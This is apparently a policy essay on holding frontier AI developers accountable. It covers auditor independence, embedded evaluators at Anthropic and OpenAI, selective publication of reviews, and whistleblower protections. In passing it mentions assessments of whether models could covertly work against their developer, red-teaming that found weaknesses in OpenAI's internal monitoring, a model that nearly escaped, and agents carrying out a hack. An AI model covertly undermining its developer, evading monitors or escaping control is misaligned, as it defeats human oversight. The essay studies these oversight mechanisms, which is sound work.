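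Companies pay their financial auditors too, and this has led to some notorious failures. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors may do for their clients and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can penalise them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contracts that make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

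Illinois has adopted only some of these protections. It bans fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't define a "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer a large consulting contract. It also doesn't create a body to inspect the auditors. California's panel would let the state revoke an auditor's licence and suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies. Assignment is the stronger remedy, because an auditor who can't lose the client has much less reason to please it.

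### What a clean report might hide

Even a competent, independent auditor can leave the public with the wrong impression. Under the Illinois act, a finding that a company "substantially complied" means roughly that it followed its procedures, but the company could advertise this as passing a safety audit. Lawyers' summaries of the act show how easily that happens. DLA Piper (2026) considers it an open question how the public versions of the reports will affect businesses that build products on the audited models.

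Financial audits have the same limit. A clean opinion means that a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and investors have learned that such a company can still go bankrupt. Readers of AI audits have not had time to learn the equivalent lesson, so the auditor needs to state this limit on the first page, along with the level of assurance and anything the audit left out.

Lawmakers can make the problem worse by attaching legal benefits to a certificate. An early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer sued over an injury had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model. The injured person could have tried to prove otherwise, but the certificate would have put them at a disadvantage even if it rested on a superficial check. The official summary of the final law contains no such presumption.

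Audit reports also go out of date. A company that passes an audit for 2027 might replace its safety committee in January 2028 and release a more dangerous model in February, while the clean report is still on its website. If the auditor had stated the conditions under which each finding holds, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, the finding about the committee would lapse in January, before the new model's release.

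## Evaluators inside the company and employees who speak out

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months with access close to an employee's, so they can ask about decisions while staff are still making them. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees the records the company kept.

No frontier AI law yet requires a developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside testing of most new frontier models, but evaluators can do that from elsewhere. A company that embeds evaluators is therefore going beyond the law, though it can usually stop when the agreement ends.

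Outside evaluators used to have far fewer rights. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asks people not to call them audits. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters reported that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

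Anthropic says it can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

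METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It can probably do without customer data in most of its work, but the other two exclusions could matter. A company that has its lawyers direct an incident investigation can often keep the results privileged. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring would become harder, and METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

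METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR's publication rights are similar to those of the middle tier, but it has much more access.

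Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also differ in that they work for the state, and a bank can't choose or remove them.

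Six people can still find serious problems, but METR's silence on a subject is reassuring only if METR says it examined that subject.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before this arrangement. In these reviews, Anthropic writes an argument that a risk is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. In its first pilot review, in October 2025, METR considered evidence such as capability tests, an alignment audit and the observed behaviour of deployed models. Much of this evidence was already in the public version of the report.

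Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, so readers can compare its opinions before and after the revision.

METR was more critical in its next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had based its argument about the catastrophic risk from models automating research partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after taking Anthropic's planned changes into account. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

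That review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. Its criticisms don't show that the models were dangerous, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is poor. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted that it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. On 20 October it published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November it published its review of the section on automated research. The first review appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so an expert should check whether METR based it on the new access or on documents Anthropic had sent earlier.

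Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when two conditions are both met, and Anthropic itself decides whether they are. Unless it decided that they were, it invited these reviews voluntarily and could stop doing so.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Its expertise is especially useful because outsiders can hardly verify Anthropic's claim that a model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for new types of weapon. But SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs approval to publish. Anthropic has good reason to keep details about weapons out of a public review, but it could redact them and leave the conclusion to SecureBio. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

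A reviewer who starts from the company's report may never learn about a problem the report leaves out. Embedded evaluators are more likely to find it, as long as staff will talk to them and they can follow up on what they hear.

### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. These reportedly included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, as long as the assessor's report still describes the flaw after OpenAI fixes it.

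OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
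|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Length | Not announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
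| Company's control over the report | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds about any internal-only model. Under the same rule, someone investigating the Hugging Face hack could have published findings on only a small part of it, because nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them without the public knowing.

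Transluce has secured some useful protections. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to the board committee.

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo in conversation that a team ignored an alert, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This unusual rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI does, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

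METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. One will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR setting its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to. The other will test OpenAI's monitoring of its models. On 22 October, METR published the results of an earlier, similar exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A short, narrow assessment can therefore find faults, though it cannot show that few remain.

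Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. An expert should treat the work as help with safety research and give it little weight as an independent check.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. HeadTopics's repost of the story quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.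 It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

OpenAI is right that standards are missing, but it could have known without them that employees can use Slack. The pilot goes beyond the company's legal duties but falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and hopes that OpenAI will use the pilot to work toward the access it promised.

OpenAI also presents the pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord too, but it calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so they could comply by hiring one without ever granting the access an employee has.

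### When to trust an embedded evaluator

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another of METR's proposals, for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

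Private interviews matter because staff may not criticise a project in front of the manager who runs it. Apollo's terms make such interviews harder, since employees who aren't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI wants to control who receives confidential information, but it could do that by training the evaluators and restricting what they publish, without learning who spoke to them.

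Evaluators also need enough expertise and time to understand what they see. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, quoted by Mother Jones, said the investigators of the Hugging Face hack had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the second, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably insist that evaluators work on company devices and premises, but security concerns don't justify controlling the evaluators' conclusions.

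An evaluator's funding is easier to check. METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An evaluator with its own funding can publish a report the company dislikes without losing income, but it could still lose its access to the company.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which some evaluators also argued that a developer should not embed anyone who has other substantial business with it.

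### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The consulting company Accenture clearly fails that condition. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. But the two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025, and they run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. If Faculty found that Anthropic's models were unsafe to deploy, Accenture could lose business from selling services built on them.

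Accenture does better on some other conditions. Faculty is a specialist AI business, and its planned work includes testing models, attacking them and assessing whether they behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An investment of that size gives Accenture a larger stake in the relationship, so it doesn't make the company more independent.

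Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR's arrangement partly supports this. Anthropic says its partnerships with other evaluators are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These arrangements mean that Anthropic doesn't rely on Accenture alone, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

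An expert can still use Faculty's findings. A report of a serious fault is more believable because Faculty's commercial ties gave it reasons to stay quiet. A favourable report needs confirmation from someone without those ties.

### How selective publication misleads

An honest evaluator can still leave the public with a false impression if the company chooses which reports to release. Suppose an outsider is 50% confident that a safeguard works. An evaluator gives a favourable report 90% of the time if the safeguard works, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After one favourable report, the outsider's confidence should be:

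(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the company commissioned three independent reports and released a single favourable one. If the safeguard works, the chance that at least one of the three is favourable is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. If it doesn't work, the chance is still 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The outsider's confidence should therefore be:

(0.5 × 0.999) ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.657) = 60%

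Even if the published report is accurate in every detail, it gives an outsider much weaker evidence than all three reports would have, because a company with a bad safeguard could probably have produced a similar report.

| Favourable reports out of three, all published | Confidence that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 0 | Below 1% |

A company that published one favourable report and withheld two bad ones could leave the public 75% confident when the full evidence supports only 6%, because the public wouldn't know the other two existed.

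Real reports contain much more than a verdict, and three evaluators who rely on the same company data may all make the same mistake. The example still shows why an expert should ask how many reviews a company commissioned as well as what the published ones found. Evaluators can help by announcing each review before they know the result, as Transluce did, so that people will ask why if the report never appears.

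This problem is most serious for evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, who need approval to publish. Anthropic could reduce it by publishing a list of every review it commissions, including any whose findings it withholds.

### Whom the law protects

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. The main laws that protect them differ in whom they cover and whom employees may tell.

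| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues in similar roles who can investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
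| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Government agencies, superiors, or colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Suspected breaches of the law |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Employees in general | Public bodies, supervisors, officers and directors | Suspected breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 |

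California's laws leave some employees unprotected if they report conduct that is dangerous but legal. If an engineer who builds data centres learns that a model nearly escaped and reports it, the general statute protects the engineer if the company broke the law. If the company's conduct was dangerous but legal, only SB 53 could apply, and it covers only people whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

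SB 53 also requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and to update them every month on its response. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Illinois's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees who report legal but dangerous conduct, and the state's frontier AI act adds a separate duty to protect whistleblowers. These protections will mainly help people who work in Illinois, where the leading developers have few of their staff.

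The EU directive is the broadest, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office accepts reports directly. But an employee in San Francisco may find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

California's protections don't clearly cover embedded evaluators, because METR's staff at Anthropic aren't Anthropic's employees, so their freedom to speak has to come from their contract. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. An Anthropic employee who confides in METR is therefore relying on Anthropic's encouragement to share information, and the company could withdraw that encouragement.

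### Promises that go further

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, which largely restates the law. It also offers all OpenAI employees an anonymous hotline, while SB 53 requires an anonymous channel only for those whose jobs involve critical safety incidents. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called the expanded policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

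American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to authorities and managers, which leaves companies freer to restrict public criticism. OpenAI once did so through an agreement for departing employees. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, saw the agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After Piper's report in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms.

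In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. This goes beyond SB 53, which doesn't protect an employee who writes a newspaper article. An expert should check whether the promise is still in the current policy and read the contracts that departing employees sign. If a contract has no non-disparagement clause, Anthropic can't silence the person who signed it later by changing its policy.

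A company that lets employees criticize it can still forbid them to reveal confidential information, so an employee may be free to call a model unsafe but not to publish the test results that would show why.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted by Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

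The three gave a different account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes it actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

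Balesni had also worked on the investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company intellectual property and called that reason a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

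OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it still planned to embed outside assessors.

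Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a rule on confidential information while doing what they understood to be their job. To judge that, an expert would need to see the rule, the information they allegedly shared, their instructions for working with METR, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

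Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but the company later signed METR for its pilot. The concern about frightened colleagues remains, and it affects the pilot directly. An OpenAI employee who wants to tell Apollo about a problem now knows that the company dismissed two people who say it had complained about how they talked to outside evaluators.

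SB 53 may do little to help the three. Korbak's internal warnings could count as protected reports if he had reasonable cause to believe they concerned a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR would not qualify by themselves.

### Using what employees say

Former employees usually know more than outsiders, but they may be angry or have seen only one part of the company. Experts should separate what a person witnessed from what the person concluded. For example, Korbak can testify to what OpenAI told him in the meeting, but his belief about the company's motive is an inference. Geo News reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team in September, wrote that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. That is a serious judgement from someone who worked there, but outsiders can't test it as it stands.

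A specific claim is more useful than a vague one. If an employee says that a team let a test continue after an alert on a certain date, an embedded evaluator can look for the alert, the messages that followed and the person who made the decision. The evaluator should also search for other alerts from the same period, so that the employee isn't the only possible source of the question.
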